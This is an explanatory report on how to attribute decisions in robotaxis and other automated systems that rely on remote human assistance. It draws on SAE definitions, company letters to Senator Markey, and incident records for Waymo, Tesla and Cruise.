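# Who decided? Attributing decisions in systems that mix autonomy with remote human assistance

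## What is remote human assistance, and in what senses can someone "decide"?

Remote human assistance is help that a person gives from a distance to an automated system while the system keeps doing the task itself. Many products that companies sell as autonomous rely on it. When such a product does something wrong, people ask whether a person or the machine decided, and that question can mean several things.

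Suppose a delivery robot stops at a grey strip of pavement that its software cannot classify with confidence. It sends a photograph to an office in another town with the question "Is the surface ahead dry?" A remote assistant, whose job is to answer such requests, looks at the photograph and clicks "yes". The strip is wet concrete, and the robot leaves two wheel tracks in it when it drives forward.

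Robotaxis work in much the same way. Software steers and brakes while remote staff supply "guidance, approvals, or clarifications", according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In content moderation, a platform's software sorts posts and passes some to human reviewers, and the platform applies their verdicts. AI agents are programs built on an AI model that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They stop at an approval prompt, a question that a person must answer before the agent takes the next step.

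### The driving terms

Driving has the most developed vocabulary for these arrangements. The usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard engineers call J3016. Its terms for remote support are fairly recent. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes them as among the main revisions in the 2021 edition.

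The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing where to go or when. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform this entire task on a sustained basis, even if only under certain conditions, such as one city or fair weather.

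A *minimal risk condition* is a "stable, stopped condition" to which the ADS or a person brings the vehicle when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull over to the shoulder or stop in its lane. At Levels 4 and 5, the two highest of SAE's six levels, the ADS must be able to reach this condition without human help. This matters for attribution because a vehicle at those levels can stop instead of following the advice it receives.

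J3016 defines *remote assistance* as "information or advice" that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task throughout. In *remote driving*, a person at a distance performs part or all of that task in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Many people call this teleoperation, but SAE International avoids the word because authors use it inconsistently.

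SAE defines a remote assistant as someone who advises the vehicle and a remote driver as someone who controls it, but the boundary is less clear in its examples. In one, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and gives the vehicle "the instruction" to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around roadworks. An instruction is ordinarily more than advice. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, uses softer terms for the same activity, calling it guidance, suggestions or recommendations. Whichever term is used, the message's effect depends on what the software does with it.

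Definitions of remote driving also differ. BSI (2023), the British standards body, includes watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", though a year earlier it had used a definition adapted from SAE's. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, treat remote monitoring as a separate category and give triggering an emergency stop as an example of what a monitor can do. So someone who watches a car from an office, ready to press the stop button, is a remote driver under BSI's 2023 definition but a monitor in the survey's classification. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, had already complained that the field had no common taxonomy.

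Another limit of J3016 is that an investigator can use it to establish who was supposed to do what in an incident, but not who actually did it. Its roles follow from the design of the system and the instructions to the user, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. SAE International also calls its levels technical rather than legal.

### What the person is there to do

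The person at the other end can have any of several jobs, and engineers have built versions of all of them for cars.

The most familiar form is direct control. The car sends its sensor data over a mobile network, and a person with a steering wheel and pedals sends commands back. The main difficulties are network delay and the person's poor sense of the car's surroundings. Majstorović and colleagues also describe a variant, shared control, in which software checks each command and overrides those it rates as unsafe, so the remote driver does not always have the final say.

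A person can instead choose among options. In what the survey calls interactive path planning, software generates many possible paths, groups similar ones and shows the person the best of each group. The person picks one, and the software then adjusts it to avoid obstacles and smooth the ride. The person makes a real choice, but only among the paths the software offers, and the car may not follow the chosen path exactly.

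Approving a proposal is narrower still, since the person can only accept or refuse a single option. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with an AI agent writing a report. An agent that treats its user as a *consultant* might ask what the report should be like, while one that treats its user as an *approver* picks a format and asks only for confirmation. The paper raises the concern of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. It also points out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning money poses similar risks to one that needs no approval at all.

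A remote assistant can also answer a factual question, as the delivery robot's assistant did. The person reports what is there, and the software works out what to do about it. The driving version is called perception modification. When a car is stuck behind something it has misread, the person outlines the object on a screen, and the ADS reclassifies that area as free space or as an obstacle and plans its own way on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a real case similar to the robot's. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was not asked whether the car should go, replied "No", and the car drove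 past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

Finally, a person may watch without acting. Feng and colleagues call this user an *observer*, who can read the agent's activity logs but can intervene only by using an emergency switch that shuts everything off. An observer who could have pressed the switch but didn't still played a role, because they let the outcome stand.

These jobs can't be reliably ranked by how much influence the human has. A person's one-word answer about a school bus can determine what the car does next, while under shared control the software can cancel a person's turn of the steering wheel.

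### Levels of automation

The practice of ranking such arrangements goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how people at the surface could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer's help. Its scale of automation has ten levels. At the lowest, the person makes every decision and the computer at most carries it out. A little higher, the computer offers options, and higher still it recommends one. At level five, it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. At level ten, it acts alone and also determines whether to tell anyone.

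The delivery robot could be at level five or level six, depending on what it does when nobody clicks. The exchange itself does not show this.

Later scales derive from this one. *Driving Into the Future* attributes much of the thinking behind SAE's driving levels to Sheridan. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this lineage to AI agents and adopts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows, some scales describe the machine's role and others the user's, so "consultant" means the AI on one scale and the human on another.

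Sheridan and Verplank's scale loses detail that matters for attribution, because it gives one number to a job with several stages. Later researchers separated gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and gave each stage its own level. That suits the robot better, since the remote assistant helped to analyse the scene while the software decided what to do and moved the robot. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of the limits software developers set on AI autonomy, returned to a single scale because it makes very different tasks comparable. That is a fair reason in a survey, but such comparisons are of little use to someone investigating one incident.

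A level also describes a relation between one person and one computer at the moment of action, but much of the human contribution comes earlier. *Human control of AI systems* breaks the supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. The level doesn't reflect earlier human choices, such as what the delivery robot does when no answer arrives and how many robots each assistant looks after.

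A level of autonomy is also a property of the design. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user, so a very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers make it ask before each step. This definition is useful for developers, but under the same design, an occasional approval can change the outcome while most make no difference.

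### Four questions inside "who decided?"

Researchers who study blame tend to treat several ideas as one. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants read about a two-member team that assesses loan applications, then used sliders to rate which member the outcome depended on, which was most responsible and which should take most of the punishment. The study counts all three ratings as measures of responsibility, with a separate rating for who had more choice. Grouping the three may be good enough for an overall impression of blame, but in a case like the robot's, they could point to different parties.

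Before the robot sent the photograph, its software had rated the strip as probably dry. Its engineers had programmed it to go on if no answer came within twenty seconds. The remote assistant was using the login of a colleague who had opened the console that morning and then gone to lunch.

*Whose input changed the outcome?* To find out, take the input away and ask what the system would have done. Any human input to a running system is an intervention, but an *outcome-changing intervention* is one without which the system would have done something else. The click on "yes" fails this test. The robot would have rolled into the concrete anyway, a few seconds later, so the software's own rating and the timer settled the matter. Had the engineers made the robot wait for as long as it took, the same click on the same photograph would have changed the outcome. (Where several inputs would each have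 been enough alone, this simple test breaks down, and researchers have more formal measures.)

*Who had the authority and the means to choose otherwise?* The remote assistant did, because clicking "no" would have sent the robot back, even though clicking "yes" made no difference. A person can also have the authority to choose without the means to choose well. If the photograph was too dark to show the wet sheen, the assistant could still click either button but had no good way of knowing which was right. Drivers of partly automated cars are in a related position. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes how they must stay constantly attentive despite having a smaller role in controlling the car, often without understanding how well they or the system can react.

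The record names the colleague who was at lunch. The log holds a time, the colleague's login and the word "yes", so anyone who reads it later will conclude that this colleague cleared the robot to go. A proper *decision record* would let an outsider reconstruct who contributed what. To do that, it would have to include the photograph, the software's earlier rating, the timer and the identity of the person who was actually at the desk.

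*Who must answer for it?* The builder who has to lay the concrete again will send the bill to the company that runs the robots, and the company may well have to pay it whatever the log contains. Someone can have to answer for a harm without having caused it by their own act or having been able to prevent it at the time. Studies reviewed in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) similarly found that people held the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible even though they had no direct control, partly because people expected the occupants to foresee possible harm. There may also be responsibility gaps, the philosophers' term for cases in which it seems that someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for doing so. The concrete is probably not such a case, since the company chose the timer.

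## What happens when a robotaxi asks a person for help?

A request for remote assistance usually takes seconds. The automated driving system (ADS) sends a question with live video, a remote assistant answers, and the ADS determines what to do with the answer. Most public information about this process comes from the companies themselves. Seven of them replied to questions from Senator Markey in February and March 2026: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo has published the most detail.

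### From trigger to answer

A request begins with what AVSC calls a trigger, a situation beyond what the designers built the ADS to handle. In the consortium's example, reported in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary lane lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The ADS detects the lines but needs someone to confirm that it may follow them.

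Waymo uses a lower threshold: its cars also send requests when the ADS "can confidently proceed" but more context might help, according to its letter to Markey. The triggers for requests also change as the software improves. At Motional, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 but account for about 6 percent now, because the cars have become better at going around them.

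The software decides whether to ask for help, so a vehicle that confidently misreads a scene sends no request. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that remote assistance could become a safety problem in this way, when a car should have called but instead "is driving confused without realizing it". Something similar happened in April 2026, when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones without recognising them. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists among the remedies "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that have already entered such a zone. The remedies were not enough. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November,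 and Waymo has since taken its cars off freeways nationwide.

Once the ADS has sent a request, software assigns it to someone. Waymo draws on a common pool of assistants, and each request goes to a free person certified for that type of question. Checking whether a cabin is clean requires a lower certification than suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior group based in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, police and towing. At Tesla, requests enter a queue, and staff can connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns it to them. Zoox monitors its assistants' workload and offers fewer robotaxis when they cannot keep up.

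The person who answers has therefore usually not been following the car, and knows the scene only through the remote interface. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live feeds from the exterior cameras, a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it, and a rewind function. Zoox's staff can also hear what the vehicle's microphones pick up and see what the ADS intends to do next. Seeing the software's interpretation can help the assistant spot a mistake, but it can also lead them to repeat it. The camera feeds are the better check because they show the scene before the software has labelled anything.

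At Waymo, the ADS mostly asks questions and a remote assistant answers them. If cones are arranged in an unusual pattern, the ADS might ask which lane they close. Some answers affect the car's route only indirectly, by marking a lane as closed. In other cases, the assistant asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, draws a path for it.

The ADS treats even a path drawn by the assistant as a proposal. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. The session then ends, and the assistant returns to the pool. If a car still cannot continue after receiving help, Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

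### While the vehicle waits

Waymo says the ADS keeps making its own decisions after it requests help, and that it resolves "a vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. For example, a delivery van blocking the lane may drive off. The person then contributes nothing to the outcome, even though the system requested help. Some requests are redundant by design. After a collision, the ADS asks a person to confirm what happened, but Waymo built it to pull over with or without the confirmation.

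Other requests hold the car in place. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the ADS first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits however long the answer takes. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars handled the outage for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

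Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to a company post quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The fleet also logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to move the rest. Waymo says some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, since traffic was bad everywhere.

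The commission counts such a stop only if the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo objects that unless an expert reviews each stop, nobody can be certain the help was necessary. The objection serves Waymo's interests, but it is correct, so the company's routine data cannot always show whether the car needed the remote assistant's help to proceed.

The dark-signal check is at level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the car does not move until someone approves. With other requests, the same car is free to act without an answer. An investigator who knows only that a request was pending therefore can't tell what would have happened if nobody had replied.

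To reduce the backlog, Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and leads to fewer requests. Where this works, part of the decision moves from many separate answers about intersections to one entry about the region.

If nobody answers or the connection fails, every company's fallback is some form of safe stop. Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway. Motional's cars have usually stopped or slowed to a crawl before they ask for help, and they stay in a minimal risk condition until field staff arrive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without help. The blackout partly supports this objection, because a car that has stopped in an intersection is stable but blocks traffic.

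### How the companies' designs differ

The table combines the seven companies' letters with the follow-up answers on delay that Markey's office collected. Delay is the time, in milliseconds, a signal takes to travel one way.

| Company | What the person can do | Remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No | No figure |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No | 100–140, worst case 500 |
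| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, issue short commands | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | No figure |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest lanes or paths | No, by its own account | Medians: 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No | Worst case 333 |

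May Mobility sets a boundary in advance on what the ADS can do without human approval. The ADS chooses its own actions within that boundary. A person must approve any action it proposes outside the boundary, but the ADS can still reject, adjust or delay what the person suggests. So when one of the company's vehicles does something unusual, the engineers who set the boundary, the software that proposed the action and the person who approved it may all have contributed to the decision.

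At Motional the car sends its own plan along with the request. The assistant can approve the plan or offer a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded pick-up area. If the assistant approves, the idea was the software's, and if the assistant replaces the plan, it was a person's. The car's movements might look the same from the street. (Motional also told Markey that it has no "Remote Assistance Operators", only "Remote Vehicle Assistance". Under SAE's definitions the work is remote assistance either way.)

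Aurora and Nuro gave few details beyond the principle that people advise and the ADS drives. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only after the ADS requests it.

Tesla is the exception. Its staff can give advice, but they can also change the vehicle's path, send it to another destination, reboot its systems and "nudge" it a short distance forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, they can take direct control, but only from a standstill, after the ADS grants access, and at no more than 10 mph. Tesla says this lets staff quickly move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. In SAE's terms, the same Tesla employee can switch from remote assistant to remote driver.

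Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops on a fast road next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. That person chooses when the car moves and roughly where it goes, which is hard to tell apart from Tesla's nudge. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

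There is a case for some remote driving. When a Waymo car was in the way at the scene of a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get in and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues that developers should choose between remote assistance and remote driving based on where the vehicle operates and which situations it will meet there.

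Good information on Chinese operators is scarce. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use real teleoperation, and Waymo told Markey that some Chinese companies do. Neither is a first-hand source.

### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

Transmission delay affects remote driving twice, because the picture reaches the driver late and the command then reaches the car late. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, a car travelling at 30 mph will cover nearly seven metres after something appears in front of it before a remote driver's command can arrive, even if the driver reacts instantly. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the distance is a little over two metres. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

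With remote assistance, the vehicle brakes for itself, so a slow connection does not slow its reactions. However, the advice may be out of date by the time it arrives. Most of the delay comes from the person, who has to look at the scene and type or click an answer. If this takes five seconds, the extra tenth of a second it takes to reach someone in the Philippines adds little to the total.

Markey's office criticises Waymo's overseas centres, where the delay is two-thirds higher than at the American ones. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, and that its American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Both could be right. The extra delay would matter if a moving car needed an immediate answer to avoid a crash, but Waymo says requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. No federal standard defines how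 much delay is acceptable in remote assistance, and Markey's office found no research on the question.

The total time from a request to the vehicle's response would be more informative, especially in the worst cases. When Markey asked for it, Waymo replied that requests get an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and gave no worst case. The average can be seconds even if some answers are slow, as they were on the evening of the blackout, when some cars waited at intersections for them.

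Zoox says old information does no harm because the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This safeguard works only if the robotaxi can recognize such guidance.

### Can the vehicle reject bad advice?

Markey's office reports that all seven companies gave an assurance of this kind, but their wording varies. Nuro says it designed its ADS to override any input from a remote assistant that could create a safety risk. Waymo says its ADS can reject suggestions and, more specifically, that it designed the ADS to refuse unsafe paths and tests this refusal with every software release. Tesla's letter is the least explicit, describing limits on speed and acceleration during remote control, as well as checks on the connection and the vehicle's health. These measures limit the damage a bad command can do but don't test whether the command is good.

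The claim is believable for paths. The ADS can check a path drawn by the assistant because its sensors detect obstacles sooner than the assistant's video shows them. Motional says its car will not proceed if there is an object in the planned path, whatever the assistant has suggested. Such a check worked in the case of Waymo's cyclist.

An answer to a factual question is much harder to check. The ADS asked because its own sensors and software had not settled the matter, so it has little to check the answer against. Suppose it cannot tell whether the lights on a bus are flashing, and a person replies that they are not. The ADS could keep looking, ask a second person, or stay where it is whenever a wrong answer would be dangerous. Changing Lanes says that Waymo's ADS can ask for clarification, or refuse, if there is a mismatch. But it can only find a mismatch if it has its own estimate to compare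 with the answer. And if it overruled people whenever it was still unsure, there would be little point in asking them.

The wrong answer about the Austin school bus was of this kind, and Markey's office takes it as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance. The case supports the narrower conclusion that a check for obstacles would probably not have stopped the car, since nothing was in its way and there was no crash. The manoeuvre was wrong because the law requires drivers to wait for a bus that is loading children, and the car needed the answer to determine whether that law applied.

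Permissions fall somewhere between paths and facts. In the consortium's construction example, the ADS can check that the shoulder is clear, but it relies on the assistant to know whether driving there is acceptable. The companies are right that the ADS controls the steering and brakes throughout. It is less clear that the ADS makes the decision when the manoeuvre depends on a fact or permission that a person supplied.

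One incident cannot show how often an ADS acts on wrong answers. A developer could measure this by giving the ADS deliberately wrong answers in simulated scenes and counting how many it acts on, with separate counts for paths, permissions and facts. None of the companies gave Markey such figures.

### The industry's best practice and the Waymo audit

Several companies cite outside standards as evidence that their remote assistance is sound. The main one is the 25-page best practice that AVSC published in November 2023. It distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, describes a basic process (the vehicle collects data, a trigger occurs, the assistant responds), and gives examples of triggers and of the data an assistant might need. It also makes suggestions about training.

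The document treats remote assistance as not critical to safety. Assistants are not supposed to spot dangers and step in, and the vehicle keeps full responsibility for operating safely. On this view, as Koopman told AutoVision News, frequent requests might be a concern for a company's costs but not for safety. That conclusion is harder to justify if a wrong answer can make a car move when it should have stayed put, and not just leave a stuck car waiting.

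The industry largely wrote this standard for itself. Aurora says it "led the charge" on the definitions, and SAE Update (2024) reports that all the consortium's members must agree before it publishes a best practice. Requiring unanimity makes members likely to follow the result, but it also lets any one of them block a demanding requirement. In August 2026 the consortium added a second document, AVSC (2026), on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants, and on the human factors that affect their performance.

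Waymo has gone further than its competitors by inviting an outside check. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days at a site, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the 2023 best practice. According to Waymo's letter, the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the work was remote assistance and not remote driving.

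This is useful evidence that Waymo runs the programme as it describes, although the public account of the audit is Waymo's own. That account includes no figures on how often assistants answer correctly or how often the ADS catches their wrong answers. The San Francisco backlog came a month after the announcement, and the wrong answer in Austin the month after that. Neither shows that the auditors made a mistake, because a company can follow the best practice and still have both problems.

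## Who decided in the incidents on record?

Four sets of robotaxi incidents have left enough public evidence for outsiders to ask who decided what. In Austin, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer. Tesla's remote drivers steered cars into obstacles. In San Francisco, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over by itself. Two years later in the same city, Waymo cars stood at dark intersections because answers from remote assistance came too slowly.

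### Austin: a wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus during the stop, five of them ordinary passenger cars.

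The ADS therefore stopped correctly before it sent a query about what it had stopped for. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing traffic prompted the query. NTSB gives the same order of events but does not say that one caused the other. If Shepardson is right, the drivers who ignored the bus helped prompt the query that the assistant answered wrongly.

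The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" was wrong, but it doesn't show which question the assistant got wrong. It also doesn't show whether the assistant had a poor picture or barely glanced at a good one, and NTSB has not published what the assistant's screen showed or how long the assistant looked at it.

The assistant's answer probably changed the outcome, since the car stayed stopped until the answer arrived. But the order of events doesn't prove this, because Waymo had just recalled its cars for a fault that could cause similar behavior. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the December 2025 recall covered software that could make a car pass a stopped school bus "after initially slowing or stopping". NTSB has not said what the car would have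 done if the assistant had replied "yes" or had not replied. If the car would have driven on anyway, the assistant's error made no more difference than the click that sent the delivery robot into wet concrete.

The system already had a poor record before anyone in Michigan answered that question. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for a bus in September 2025, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings in the months before the recall, and the Austin school district said five incidents in November came after a software update meant to solve the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) puts the district's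 count at about two dozen by January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another passing on 25 March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fixed every affected car. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the agency's filing, adds that the total is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The query is also meant to establish what caused the later incidents. Some may have come from software the update did not repair, and others from wrong answers by remote assistants, like the one on 12 January. NTSB describes an exchange with a remote assistant only for that day, so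 the public can't yet tell how many of the other passings involved one.

Waymo, as well as the assistant, could have prevented the passing. The school district had asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until its cars obeyed the law, and Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they commit these violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Neither claim is backed by enough published data to settle the matter. Austin's count is high partly because its buses have cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing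 the car.

The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the evidence. NTSB has reported a wrong answer but has not determined the probable cause, and its investigation was still open in November 2026. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January, or early 2027 at the soonest.

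### Tesla: crashes with a person driving remotely

Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote driver was controlling one of its robotaxis. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three. In Austin in July 2025, the ADS did not move the car forward, and a safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, also in Austin, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In Houston that May, a car stopped at the end of a dead-end road, and the remote driver hit a tree stump at 2 mph while trying to get it out.

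Two more crashes followed in August. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, reports that a remote driver in Dallas scraped a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while trying to free a car wedged between the SUV and a concrete mixer. In Austin, another remote driver hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. The reports on Houston and the two August crashes record only property damage.

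In four of the five cases, the ADS contributed by getting stuck: the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took control, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover. Getting stuck explains why a person was driving, but not why the car hit the fence. A stopped car would have stayed where it was without the remote driver's commands, so these are the clearest cases on record of an intervention changing the outcome.

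The Houston incident is slightly less clear than the others. Tesla wrote that the vehicle "entered a grassy slope" while "the ADS was being supported remotely", and that the "remote assistance operator" then hit the stump while continuing to recover the vehicle. The first part doesn't identify who steered onto the slope, and neither does the job title, since the same Tesla employee can both advise and drive.

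The remote drivers could have stopped, or refused to move the car until someone reached it. However, they may not have been able to see what they were about to hit. Tesla called the stump "hidden", and it has not published the camera views or the transmission delay for any of the crashes. A safety monitor was also in the car in the July 2025 and January 2026 crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026) mentions no attempt by either monitor to stop it. Tesla's managers could also have sent staff to the car.

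Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only when there is a crash. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff drive remotely without a collision, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. Motorhead makes a more useful comparison. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 include none in which a remote person was driving. This fits what those companies say about their designs, but it does not show that remote driving is more dangerous than alternatives such as leaving a car stuck in a street.

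A person crashed the car in July 2025, but outsiders had little chance of learning this until May 2026. Tesla had kept its crash narratives confidential until then, and Motorhead found that the company had reported all five crashes with the automated system "verified engaged".

### Cruise: a car that pulled over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She was injured but survived. The Nissan's driver fled.

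Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position. Fortune (2024) adds that the software had classified the event as a side collision. Getting out of traffic would be sensible after a minor side collision, but it was dangerous with someone under the car, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it might have caused further injury.

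None of the three errors involved a remote assistant. An assistant might conceivably have told the car to stay put, but a movement of 20 feet lasts only a few seconds, and the assistant would have needed about that long just to understand the scene. Only the engineers who had decided long before what the car should do after a collision had a realistic chance to prevent the movement. Waymo's cars also pull over after a collision without waiting for a person, and they depend just as much on the software's reading of the impact.

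The largest gap in the evidence is what the remote staff saw. Fortune reports that internal investigators reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening. The law firm Quinn Emanuel led the investigation, and Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers could tell which employees had opened the incident database at a given time, but not whether those employees had looked at the photographs in it, some of which showed that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

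People at Cruise then decided what to tell the authorities. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Staff met officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that day and planned to let the "video speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Journalists received a version of the video that ended before the Cruise car hit her.

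The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the second movement and had shown only part of the video. Cruise's staff said they had played or tried to play all of it, and noted that NHTSA received a full copy within hours of its meeting. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the weight of the evidence supported the staff's account of what they had tried to show, but a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw.

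Quinn Emanuel says Cruise's leaders stayed silent because they were "fixated" on correcting press reports that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident. They were right that the Nissan caused the first impact, but they left out the dragging, which Cruise's own software caused.

For its investigation, Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. But it did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, observes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about General Motors' own. The report is therefore better evidence of what Cruise's staff knew and wrote to each other than of what the regulators understood.

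### San Francisco: cars waiting in a queue

The delays during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 came from the number of requests that Waymo's cars sent to remote assistants for confirmation at dark traffic signals. When requests arrive faster than people can answer them, the backlog grows, and each new car waits longer than the one before. The cars that waited did what Waymo had designed them to do. As far as anyone knows, the assistants answered the requests in front of them and gave no wrong answers.

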